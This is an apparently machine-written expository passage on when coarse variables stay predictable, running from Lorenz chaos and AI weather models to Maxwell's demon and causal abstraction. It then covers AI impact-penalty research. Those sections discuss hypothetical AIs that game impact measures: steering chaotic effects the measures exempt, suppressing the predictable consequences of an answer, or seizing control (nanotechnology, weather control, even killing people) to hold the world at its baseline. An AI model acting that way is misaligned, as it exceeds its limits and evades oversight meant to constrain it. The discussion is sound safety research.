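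## Are closed variables insensitive to small disturbances?

A closed variable's own past is enough to predict it, but in practice nobody knows that past exactly. An error in the Ehrenfest count fades, and a one-joule error in the energy of an insulated bottle stays one joule, but other closed variables amplify small errors until a forecast is no better than a guess.

### Chaos in three variables

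Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm fluid rises and cold fluid sinks. A full description gives the velocity and temperature at every point. Lorenz wrote both as sums of waves and kept only three amplitudes:

dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. The constants σ and b depend on the fluid and the shape of the circulation, and r is the heating strength as a multiple of the level at which convection begins. Lorenz chose σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28.

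The present values of X, Y and Z determine all later values, so the model is closed. Yet the circulation reverses at irregular intervals, and two solutions that start from nearly the same values soon reverse at different times. A small difference between them grows about tenfold every 2.5 units of time, during which the circulation strengthens and weakens three or four times.

Lorenz found that each peak of Z almost exactly determines the height of the next one, so the peak height is nearly closed by itself. He idealised the relation as a rule for a number M between 0 and 1. The next value is 2M if M is below one half and 2 − 2M if it is above. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804 and 0.392. The difference doubles at each step, and after nine steps the two values are 0.4 and 0.912.

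The three equations are closed only because Lorenz dropped all the other waves. He expected them to be realistic just above the onset of convection, where r is slightly more than 1, so the chaos at r = 28 may not describe any real layer of fluid. A waterwheel that Willem Malkus and Louis Howard designed in the 1970s is a better example. Water pours in at the top and leaks out of cups around the rim. In the standard equations for the wheel, once the total amount of water has settled, the speed of rotation and the two coordinates of the water's centre of mass don't depend on any other detail of how the water is spread around the rim, so they satisfy the commuting rule exactly. Their equations are Lorenz's with b = 1, and for suitable settings the wheel reverses direction chaotically.

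### Averages over many parts

Coupled maps show that even an average over a huge number of parts can be sensitive to such small disturbances. A map here is a rule that turns a number's present value into its next one, such as Lorenz's rule for M. Suppose there are a million numbers, and each new value is 40% what the rule gives for that number and 60% the average of what it gives for all of them. The rule at most doubles the difference between two numbers, and the 40% weight reduces the result to at most 0.8 times the original difference. The numbers therefore soon agree, and their average follows Lorenz's rule by itself.

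Shifting one of the million numbers by 0.1 moves the average by only 0.0000001. But the change in the average roughly doubles at every step, so it reaches about 0.1 after 20 steps. With 10^20 numbers, this would take about 66 steps. A larger system delays the effect of a disturbance to one part but doesn't prevent it.

The average of many parts can be chaotic even when the parts don't move in unison. In 1990 Kunihiko Kaneko studied more weakly coupled maps, each chaotic but out of step with the others. If the maps were independent, the fluctuations of their average would shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of maps. Kaneko found that beyond a certain number of maps the fluctuations stopped shrinking. In 1998 he and Tatsuo Shibata measured how errors grow in the average and found chaos separate from that of the individual maps, which they called collective chaos.

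Turbulence is a more familiar case. The fluid equations are closed laws for averages over vast numbers of molecules, but their turbulent solutions are chaotic.

### Why weather forecasts have a limit

In Lorenz's 1963 model, small errors grow at the same average rate however small they are. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the forecast by the same amount, so accurate enough measurements would allow forecasts of any length. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is different, because errors in small motions spread to larger ones. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, this result was behind his 1972 talk on the butterfly effect. The 1963 equations cannot produce this result because they do not describe how motions of different sizes interact.

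A rough calculation shows how a limit can arise. Suppose that errors in eddies of one size spread to eddies twice as large in about the time an eddy takes to turn over. If the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit length) falls as k^(−5/3), the turnover time of an eddy of size L is proportional to L^(2/3). Each time we halve the size of the smallest eddies we can measure, we gain only 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, times as much extra forecast time as from the previous halving. The total is

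1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … ≈ 2.7

times the first gain. Ten halvings, which take us to eddies a thousandth of the size, already provide 99% of it. If the energy instead fell as k^(−3), eddies of all sizes would take equally long to turn over, every halving would add the same time, and there would be no limit. The observed spectrum is steep for large weather patterns and changes to the shallower slope below about 400 kilometres, according to Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*.

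Lorenz's simplified model gave a predictability limit of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. In later simulations that included the physics, tiny errors first grow in storm clouds, whose arrangement becomes unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours. Gravity waves and air flowing out of the cloud tops then spread the errors, which affect even planetary patterns after about two weeks. When Selz and Craig reduced the initial errors in a physics-based model, the forecasts at first improved steadily, but further reductions helped less and less once the errors were below about a tenth of their present size. The limit was 12 to 13 days, if a forecast counts as useless once its spread reaches a quarter of the maximum.

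The waterwheel's three variables amplify errors in their own values, whereas the large-scale winds also respond to small motions that a large-scale description leaves out, so the winds are not strictly closed.

### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of weather records to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead. Most of them are in effect closed laws for coarse variables, since the records contain no individual clouds. Selz and Craig tested whether six such models reproduce the butterfly effect. They ran each model from several starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in a forecast's starting data.

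In the most detailed physics-based simulation, the variance of the winds between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. Two AI models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, showed no rapid growth. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed it on graphics processors but not on ordinary processors, which suggests that rounding errors caused it. GraphCast and GenCast also produced noise unrelated to rain. None of the six AI models reproduced the rapid growth in a physically consistent way, and the runs without noise implied that forecasts have no fundamental limit.

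Selz and Craig suspect that networks miss the butterfly effect because of their training data. The records are estimates of the weather, with errors about a thousand times as large as the differences in the test, so a network can't learn from them how such small differences grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer a different explanation, that the records are too coarse. Their networks also missed the butterfly effect when trained on simplified climate model output, which contains no measurement errors.

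They then used an artificial system with 8 slow and 256 fast variables, also devised by Lorenz. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, were still chaotic, but their errors grew slowly and at a rate that did not depend on the errors' size, as in the 1963 equations. When networks of the same design were given every variable at every time step, their errors grew rapidly, as in the butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The coarse networks had apparently learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors those variables amplify.

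Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0 days, and tiny errors grew much faster in the 1-hour version. This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial system because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so ordinary prediction errors can accumulate more often, and because its fastest error growth was not necessarily where it rained.

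Other AI models produce many possible forecasts by adding random noise. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these with a physics-based system. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over five days, as they should. The paper also reports that the models reproduce the fast early growth at small scales poorly, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. At wavelengths near 400 kilometres, its forecasts started with less than a tenth of the physics-based system's spread, and their spread remained smaller throughout. The other three models started with close to the maximum spread, so there was little room for it to grow.

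*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges the two-week limit. It reports adjusting the starting conditions of past forecasts until an AI model predicted the weather skilfully for at least 33 days. The same starting conditions improved another model's forecasts by less. Such starting conditions therefore exist for the AI model, but this method can find them only after the weather has happened. If the AI model lacks the butterfly effect, its long forecasts are also weak evidence about the limit in the real atmosphere.

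### Outcomes and probabilities

Lorenz noted in 1963 that the statistics of turbulence are often regular even though its details are not. A small disturbance can likewise change which outcome occurs without changing how likely each outcome was. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* (Park 2023) illustrates this with the baker's map, which treats a square like dough. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left.

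The nth binary digit of a point's horizontal position x determines whether the point is in the top half after n steps. After one step, every point from the right half is in the top half and every point from the left half is in the bottom half. Moving the starting point by 1/2,048 of the square's width always changes whether it is in the top or bottom half after 11 steps. But if we know only which half the point started in, the chance that it is in the top half after 11 steps is exactly one half, whether it started on the left or the right.

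Park applies this to the butterfly. If it had not flapped its wings, a particular tornado might not have happened, but after enough time a tornado is equally probable with or without the flap. Two tests of causation that normally agree therefore conflict, and Park concludes that there is no definite answer to whether the flap caused the tornado. The probabilities are equal only for someone who does not know the exact microstate. Given the microstate, each probability is 0 or 1, and they can differ.

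### How averages respond to a small push

Some disturbances do change the probabilities, though small ones usually change them only slightly. Another chaotic rule for a number between 0 and 1 stretches a fraction p of the left half over the whole right half, and the rest of the left half over the whole left half. It also stretches a fraction q of the right half over the whole left half, and the rest of the right half over the whole right half. From almost every starting point, the number spends a share q/(p + q) of its time in the left half.

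With p and q both equal to 0.5, the rule doubles small differences at each step. Lowering p to 0.49 therefore changes the sequence completely within about ten steps. But the share of time spent on the left rises only from 50% to 50.5%, or to 51.0% with p = 0.48. Physicists call it linear response when averages change in proportion to the disturbance.

If the push varies over time, the effects of its past values add up. Let f(t) be the strength of the push at time t, and let R(s) be the change in the average a time s after a brief push of unit strength. The formula that Falasca uses then gives the total change in the average as

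∫₀ᵗ R(s) f(t − s) ds.

In Hasselmann's model, R(s) is e^(−κs), where κ is the strength of the pull back to normal. A constant push f therefore eventually shifts the average by f/κ, which is larger when the pull is weaker.

Linear response becomes unreliable near a tipping point, where a small change in conditions moves a system into a different long-run state. Suppose p and q are both 0.001, so the number changes sides about once in a thousand steps. Lowering p by 0.0005 raises the share of time on the left from 50% to 67%, whereas the same change at p = q = 0.5 raises it by only 0.025 percentage points. If p reaches zero, a number in the left half never leaves it. As p and q shrink, the slow mode lasts longer, the response grows, and it stays proportional to the push over a narrower range of pushes.

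Some chaotic systems lack linear response even far from any obvious tipping point. In the logistic map, which replaces x with rx(1 − x), values of r that give chaos lie arbitrarily close to values for which x settles into a repeating cycle. The map's long-run averages do not vary smoothly with r.

Even where linear response holds, a model trained on ordinary conditions may predict the response wrongly. Falasca describes a test of ACE2, an AI climate model trained on weather records. Researchers warmed the model's sea surface one region at a time and recorded how the flow of energy between the Earth and space changed. ACE2 failed to reproduce this relation quantitatively. Later work corrected this problem, but Falasca expects general-purpose climate models of this kind to keep having trouble with such responses. He also warns that a model can predict the shift in an average correctly and get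 the change in variance wrong.

### The storm and the election

An impact measure can compare either outcomes or forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike any of ten towns whether or not an AI acts, but the AI's action disturbs the air enough that the town struck if it acts is independent of the town struck if it doesn't. The two towns are the same with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the outcomes differ with probability 0.9. The forecasts are identical, with a probability of 0.1 for each town.

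Comparing outcomes would also fail to detect real control over the storm. If the AI could send the storm to a chosen town with certainty, there would still be a 0.1 probability that the storm would have hit that town without the AI. So the outcomes would differ with probability 0.9, the same as when the AI had no control. But the forecasts would differ greatly, because the chosen town's probability would rise from 0.1 to 1.

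Stuart Armstrong made a similar point in 2012, when he proposed a penalty based on groups of similar worlds. The AI would estimate each group's probability with the AI switched on and with it off, then take the difference. An AI that estimated the size of the difference directly might predict that its actions would move a hurricane, but not where, and conclude that its impact was large. For each of the ten towns, Armstrong's method gives |0.1 − 0.1| = 0. Estimating the difference directly gives 0.18, the probability that the storm strikes the town in exactly one of the two cases.

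*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* describes an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein do not count this as high impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election. They propose to count only changes that one could have predicted.

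But small predictable effects can add up. Suppose a million voters each choose Alice or Bob with equal probability, and a certain breakfast raises the chance of a vote for Alice from 50% to 50.1%. If the AI serves it to all of them, Alice's expected total rises by 1,000 votes. This is twice the standard deviation of her total, so her chance of winning rises from 50% to about 98%. This large impact would show up in a comparison of forecasts for the winner, but barely in a comparison of forecasts for individual voters.

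The result also depends on how well the forecaster can predict. In the storm example, suppose a better forecaster can narrow the possible towns to a few, with one forecast for if the AI acts and another for if it does not. We can measure the difference between the two forecasts by the largest gap in the probabilities they give to the same set of towns.

| Towns that remain possible | Average difference between the forecasts |
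|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 |

The same action therefore has no impact according to a poor forecaster and a large impact according to a perfect one. This difference may matter little for weather more than about two weeks ahead, because no realistic forecaster could narrow down the towns. It matters more over shorter periods, when a good enough forecaster could choose the breakfast in order to elect Alice.

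Armstrong and Levinstein see some advantage in limited foresight. If an AI can't predict an event well, its two probabilities for the event will tend to be close, which helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But limited foresight can also hide ordinary harm. An AI that doesn't know a chemical is poisonous will forecast the same number of illnesses whether or not it releases the chemical into a river, so its penalty for those illnesses will be zero.

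## Does closure survive an agent that acts on the details?

A proof of closure applies only to the dynamics it assumes. In the Ehrenfest model, the number of molecules on the left is closed because every molecule has the same chance of moving at each step. An agent that can tell molecules apart and treat them differently changes this rule, so the proof no longer applies. Rosas and colleagues state the same limit for causal states, which predict the result of an intervention only if the intervention leaves the system's conditional probabilities unchanged.

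This problem arises when the agent keeps acting on the molecules. An agent that rearranges them once and leaves does not cause it, because the count is closed from every starting arrangement.

### Two marked molecules

Take four molecules, mark two of them, and put an agent at the opening between the chambers. The agent lets marked molecules leave the left chamber but stops them from entering it. If the random choice falls on a marked molecule on the right, that molecule stays where it is. The unmarked molecules move as before. With two molecules on the left, the next count has these probabilities:

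| Marked molecules on the left | Falls to 1 | Stays at 2 | Rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Without the agent, the first row would apply in all three cases. With the agent, the next count depends on which molecules are on the left, so the count is no longer closed. Past counts provide some of the missing information. For example, if the count stays the same for a step, the agent must have stopped a marked molecule, so at least one is on the right. But past counts aren't always enough to tell how many marked molecules are there.

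The agent breaks the symmetry between molecules that made the count closed, but swapping the two marked molecules, or the two unmarked ones, still makes no difference. The numbers of marked and unmarked molecules on the left are therefore jointly closed. Here, adding the detail that the agent uses is enough to restore closure.

The failure is also temporary. A marked molecule that leaves never comes back, and even if both start on the left, both are gone after six steps on average. From then on only the two unmarked molecules move, and the count is closed again under a different law. It can't rise above 2, and its long-run average is 1 instead of 2. If the agent admits marked molecules half the time, they keep coming and going, and the count never becomes closed again.

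An agent can also control a variable without breaking closure, by changing the law the variable follows. An agent that stops every molecule from entering the left chamber treats all molecules alike, so the chamber's present count still determines the probabilities for its next count. But the count can now only fall, and it eventually reaches zero.

### Maxwell's demon

The agent that stops every molecule is a version of Maxwell's demon, from a thought experiment that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1867. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) describes two forms of the demon. A pressure demon lets molecules through a door between two chambers in one direction only, so pressure builds up on one side. A temperature demon measures molecules' speeds and lets fast ones pass one way and slow ones the other, so one chamber warms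 up while the other cools. In an undisturbed gas, differences in pressure and temperature even out. The demon seems to reverse this without doing any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

Marian Smoluchowski showed that a trapdoor alone cannot do the demon's job, because one light enough for single molecules to push open would itself jitter with heat and let molecules through both ways. The demon needs information, which it has to store. According to Landauer's principle, resetting one bit of memory releases heat of at least k_B T ln 2, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This is also the most work that one bit of information about a molecule's position can yield, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. In the first experimental test, a laser held a tiny silica bead in one of two positions, which served as the bit. The average heat released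 by erasing the bit stayed above Landauer's bound and approached it as the erasure became slower.

*Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (Kastner, 2025) attributes the entropy increase to measurement rather than erasure, but arrives at the same amount. Only the total matters for an agent that has to both measure and erase. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) gives a lower limit on this total that depends only on how much information the measurement provides.

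The limit is low. Moving all the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air into one half takes about one bit per molecule, or 0.07 joules in total, about enough to lift an apple seven centimetres. A piston that slowly squeezes the gas into half its volume at constant temperature needs the same amount, so the demon has no advantage over a piston, but the energy required is hardly an obstacle. The difficulty is measuring some 10^19 molecules and acting on each in time. Rosas and colleagues consider it almost impossible to change the momentum of one particular molecule in a glass of water, whereas anyone can warm the whole glass. Physicists have built working demons, but for very small systems. One used measurements of a single extra electron to extract work from heat.

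### The Lucas critique

Maxwell's demon has to inspect the molecules, but a government can change the behaviour of millions of people without knowing anything about them individually, because they respond to its policies. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations between economic aggregates can therefore shift when policy changes.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and half a percentage point lower for each point by which inflation exceeds expectations. As long as inflation varies around 2% and people expect 2%, the records will fit the equation

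unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

A government that relies on this equation might raise inflation to 6%, hoping to reduce unemployment to 3%. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%. The equation was accurate under the old policy, but only the rule that includes expectations holds under both policies. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) argues that a policy can change people's behaviour in ways other than through their expectations, so the problem affects any statistical model of an economy.

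Economists disagree about how large the effect is. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts two studies. In 2005, Rudebusch found that the critique had "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy, and thought it unlikely that his test had been too weak to detect shifts. Lindé had concluded in 2001 that another common test cannot detect the problem in small samples. If Lindé is right, many reassuring results from that test are weak evidence that the problem is small. Rudebusch's finding concerns policy changes that had already happened, so it provides little evidence about much larger ones.

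Some of the relevant behaviour never appears in the data. If a central bank can keep inflation low just by being ready to raise interest rates sharply, the sharp rise never happens, and no record can show whether the bank would have gone through with it.

Lucas may have been too pessimistic about remedies. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) argues that he overstated the difficulty, since economists can, for example, use unexpected policy changes to separate the effect of policy from the economy's effect on policy. According to *A Lucas Critique Compliant SVAR model with Observation-driven Time-varying Parameters* (2021), Lucas seems to suggest that a model of aggregates could be adequate if its parameters respond to policy. But economists have to estimate that response from past policies, which may be a poor guide to a policy nobody has tried.

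### Causal abstraction

Research on causal abstraction concerns when a coarse model correctly predicts the results of interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) starts with a list of allowed interventions on the detailed model, each of which fixes some of its variables. Each one needs a counterpart in the coarse model. The commuting rule must then hold for interventions, so intervening on the detailed model and then coarse-graining must give the same probabilities as making the corresponding intervention directly on the coarse model.

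Total cholesterol fails this test. It is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and Rubenstein and colleagues assume that LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Two diets can then raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on that risk. They offer this as the reason early experiments disagreed.

An average can pass if all its parts have the same total effect. Suppose n inputs influence m outputs. If raising any one input by one unit raises the outputs by a units in total, then raising the average input by one unit raises the average output by an/m, however the increase is spread over the inputs. Strong lumpability also requires equal totals, but of transition probabilities. The result for averages covers only interventions that set all the inputs at once, all the outputs at once, or both. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that the match would no longer be exact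 if more interventions were allowed.

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) object that this definition gives the modeller too much freedom. If doing nothing is the only option on the list, and each model has only one possible outcome, two unrelated models can each count as a coarse version of the other. Their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, and requires every possible intervention on the coarse variables to have a detailed counterpart.

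The reverse need not hold. In one of their examples, two advertisements influence 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the coarse model records only each group's total. Running an advertisement is an intervention in both models, but forcing one voter to vote yes has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it constrains the group's total without fixing it.

Strong lumpability meets part of this standard. If an agent can intervene only by choosing the positions of all the molecules at some moment, each intervention corresponds to setting the count, and every arrangement with that count gives the same probabilities for later counts. Holding one molecule on the left has no counterpart at the level of counts, for the same reason as forcing one voter. Stopping the marked molecules has no counterpart either, because it changes the rule for their movement instead of setting the count.

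Beckers and Halpern also require the two models to match for every probability distribution over chance events, not just the actual one. In the Ehrenfest model, the chance event is which molecule moves. Suppose molecule 1 always moves. If molecules 1 and 2 are on the left, the count falls from 2 to 1, but if molecules 3 and 4 are on the left instead, it rises to 3. The count therefore fails this requirement, although it is strongly lumpable. The stricter requirement is the right one when an agent can choose which molecule moves.

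*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) is more pessimistic about everyday macrovariables, because the effect of changing them often depends on how one does it. Suppose X₁ influences Y₁ while Y₂ influences X₂, and we track only X, the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y, the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that X causes Y, while someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the reverse.

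In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether existing measures can tell valid coarse models from invalid ones. They compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, altering either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. Measures of fit to observations did not reliably detect the mismatch. Only causal measures did, and only if they also included interventions on the parts of the system that the coarse model leaves out.

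Their own measure passed every test and can give a stable result with as few as 30 sampled interventions. But an agent does not choose its interventions at random, and one that benefits from breaking the coarse model may look for the interventions that break it. If one intervention in a hundred does so, 30 random trials will miss them all with probability 0.99^30, or 74%.

### Crossing a barrier

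Some variables are stable only while the system stays within certain limits. A material's colour, for example, is conserved only as long as the material doesn't melt. A commenter on *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* points out that these conditionally conserved quantities can carry more information over a distance than permanently conserved ones like energy, and can have dynamics of their own because they sometimes change.

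An energy barrier often keeps such a quantity constant, and estimates of how long it will last are usually based on the assumption that only random thermal motion can cross the barrier. At one attempt per picosecond, a barrier of 60 times the thermal energy holds for millions of years. At room temperature, that barrier is only about 2.5 × 10^-19 joules high, which is less than the energy of a single photon of visible light. An agent that can deliver that energy to the right place does not have to wait for thermal motion to do it. The agent could also heat the material. Doubling the absolute temperature halves the barrier relative to the thermal energy, which cuts the typical wait to 11 seconds if the barrier itself stays the same. A third option is to add a catalyst, which opens a path with a lower barrier.

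The energy of a gas in a bottle is conditionally conserved too, because it stays constant only while nobody heats or opens the bottle. No agent can change the total energy of an isolated system that includes the agent, but conservation of the total does not prevent the agent from changing the energy of a part. How long a variable has lasted without interference is therefore weak evidence about how long it will last once an agent has a reason to change it.

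### Chaotic effects caused on purpose

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna describes a dilemma that chaos creates for impact measures. Almost every action has large effects that nobody can predict. Someone who takes a different route to work may change which people are born later. If an impact measure counts such effects, almost every action counts as high-impact. People avoid this problem by holding each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. But if the measure exempts effects that are hard to predict, an AI might be able to cause them on purpose, and so may have an incentive to work through them.

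A variable that is hard to predict can still be easy to steer. Lorenz's rule for the number M, for example, leaves the value 2/3 unchanged but doubles any small deviation from it at each step, so a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 0.1 after seven steps. An agent that measures M to within 0.001 at every step and nudges it back towards 2/3 can keep it within 0.002 of that value indefinitely, with nudges of at most 0.003. The agent needs to predict only one step ahead.

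One reply to the dilemma is to compare forecasts instead of outcomes. In the storm example, this comparison detected deliberate control and ignored accidental effects. It works only if the forecaster knows what the AI knows, including its plan. In the example with M, a forecaster who assumes that the AI will nudge M once and then stop will predict almost no effect twenty steps later, but would predict a large effect if told that the AI will keep correcting M.

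Krakovna suggests that the easiest solution may be to limit how well the AI can model the effects of its actions, though this would make it less useful. The limit would also have to cover short-range predictions, since those are enough to steer M.

Another reply is to measure changes in what agents can achieve instead of changes in events. Chaos may put the air molecules in different places whatever the AI does, but if the AI breaks a vase, then in every one of those futures it is harder to have an intact vase. Krakovna expects chaotic effects to stop being a problem if the measure uses a well-chosen set of goals, though choosing those goals is then the difficult part.

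Others would prefer to examine the AI's internal workings for signs that it is optimising a part of the world it should leave alone. This is the most direct way to distinguish deliberate effects from accidental ones, but it may first require a better account of what it means for a system to optimise something, or even to represent it.

Energy barely limits this kind of steering. Choosing one of ten towns takes about 3.3 bits, and the thermodynamic minimum for that is around 10^-20 joules. In practice, the agent is limited by how accurately it can measure, how fast it can calculate and whether it can reach the places where a small push would matter. For a storm more than two weeks away, errors from small-scale motions would outweigh the effect of a single early push, so the agent would have to keep measuring and correcting as the weather developed. That would probably require instruments and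 equipment over a wide area, which are much easier to notice than a disturbance in the air.

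## How have AI impact measures chosen what to track?

Most proposed impact measures change the AI's goal. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein write the new goal as

U = u − μR.

Here u is success at the task, such as making paperclips, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets the weight of that penalty. They cap u at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty but put no limit on R, so that success can never outweigh the penalty for a very large impact. For example, if u can't exceed 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the AI will never choose a plan for which it expects μR to be more than 1.

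Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. They imagine that the signal that turns it on travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The AI compares its forecast of the world given that the signal arrives (X) with its forecast given that it doesn't (¬X).

### Twenty billion questions

In 2012 Armstrong proposed grouping possible worlds by a huge number of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Two worlds with nearly the same measurements belong to the same group, whether or not the AI is running in them. The grouping makes it possible to compare a forecast in which the AI runs with one in which it doesn't. Comparing the forecasts world by world doesn't work, because every complete world either contains the running AI or doesn't, and so has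 probability zero in one of them.

Armstrong and Levinstein call the later version "twenty billion questions". Besides the air pressure in Dhaka, their examples include the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the full list of values in world w, the penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

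Hardly anyone cares about Io's rotation for its own sake. It is included in the hope that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing something on a long and varied list, and that each new item adds a constraint the AI must satisfy along with the others. The items don't need careful definitions. For example, the stock exchange numbers could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the AI could still compare the noise it expects given X with the noise it expects given ¬X. *Low impact agency* adds that a feature nobody values can stand in for one that people do value, as long as a large change in the unvalued feature implies a large change in the valued one.

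The formula does not quite match this reasoning. Each V_w is a complete set of answers, and when the list is long every complete set is extremely improbable. Suppose the list has a million yes/no items, which are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" without the AI. One can measure the gap between the two forecasts in at least three ways:

| What the AI does | Largest gap for one complete set of answers | Largest gap for any collection of such sets | Largest gap for one item |
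|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one item certain to be "yes" | almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raises every item's chance of "yes" from 50% to 50.1% | almost 0 | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| Makes every item certain to be "yes" | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.5 |

The published formula corresponds to the first column of gaps. It barely responds to anything short of total control, and adding more items makes it even less sensitive. The second measure detects a single changed item, but it also heavily penalizes many tiny shifts, which a useful AI may be unable to avoid. The third gives tiny shifts only a tiny penalty, so it would miss a million small pushes that together decide an election. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula could work too. They describe the list as a box around the baseline that the AI must stay inside, which fits the third measure best.

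They also say that the list can't include items too closely connected to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. It can include a whole country's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to detect among normal fluctuations. They add that an AI that already controlled the world could set every item to whatever value it liked, so the list has to prevent it from gaining that control.

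Choosing μ is also risky. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful, but the first value at which it acts might already be dangerous. There may be no safe value. If people notice that the AI has done anything, the news might affect AI research, economic policy and much else, all of which would count as impact.

One remedy is to exempt the result that people want. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random pick replaces its recommendation if the AI is never turned on. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the designers make an announcement. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make that announcement. The AI can therefore make the announcement much more likely than 1 in 1,000, but the world that follows has to resemble one in which a random pick happened to be the best stock. A simpler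 version exempts any message the AI sends, but the message itself could then cause harm without adding to the penalty.

### Holding the world to its baseline

In 2012 a commenter replied to Armstrong that an AI with such a penalty would end up using nanotechnology on a massive scale to try to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world as close as possible to the path it would have taken without the AI. The penalty would thus give the AI a reason to gain power, which it was supposed to prevent.

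The encyclopedia-style entry *low impact* gives related examples. An AI that cures cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. An AI that cannot avoid disturbing the weather might build a weather-control system so that its later actions don't disturb the weather again.

The replies answered the part of the objection about chaos. Armstrong's penalty compares forecasts, so it ignores unpredictable effects on the weather, as in the storm example, and the AI has no reason to cancel them. One commenter suggested imagining that a hurricane happens when an odd number of a million small events occur. Changing one event always changes the outcome, but it hardly changes the forecast unless the forecaster knows nearly all the others. Even with only 100 other events, each known with 90% confidence, changing one event alters the probability of a hurricane by 0.8^100,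 or about 2 × 10^-10.

Effects that the AI can predict are harder to deal with. In another commenter's example, researchers ask an AI whether a computer program ever stops. The AI works out that the answer "yes" would complete a proof, which would lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer might be worse, because it would reveal that the question matters. The AI therefore has a reason to answer and then suppress the consequences.

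Armstrong's defence was that the AI can always do nothing. He proposed basing the penalty on the worst deviation of any item at any moment, instead of an average. An AI that seized control and then put everything back would still be penalised for the seizure, and since u is bounded, it would gain little in return. This works only if the seizure changes some item on the list when it happens. Using the worst deviation over all time also creates a problem, because people's use of the AI will by itself make the world very different 100 million years from now. The commenter who pointed this out suggested giving later deviations less weight.

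Another defender suggested penalising the AI only for effects outside a sealed box during the next hour. Before the hour ended, people would destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they would read afterwards. He conceded that this was just a formal version of telling the AI to stay in the box.

Later researchers switched to a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the AI has cured cancer, the cure is part of the baseline, so undoing it would count as a new impact. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline because it avoids penalising one action several times and gives inaction a penalty of zero.

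This removes the incentive to reverse old effects, but *Low impact agency* describes other problems. If a self-driving car is entering a bend, doing nothing means crashing, so the baseline is a crash. Some reversal is also desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. An AI that chooses a long plan all at once can still have a reason to offset its effects within the plan. The new baseline also may not prevent the weather-control scheme, since an AI that plans ahead may still gain from anything that makes its later actions differ less from inaction.

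### A list set by the task

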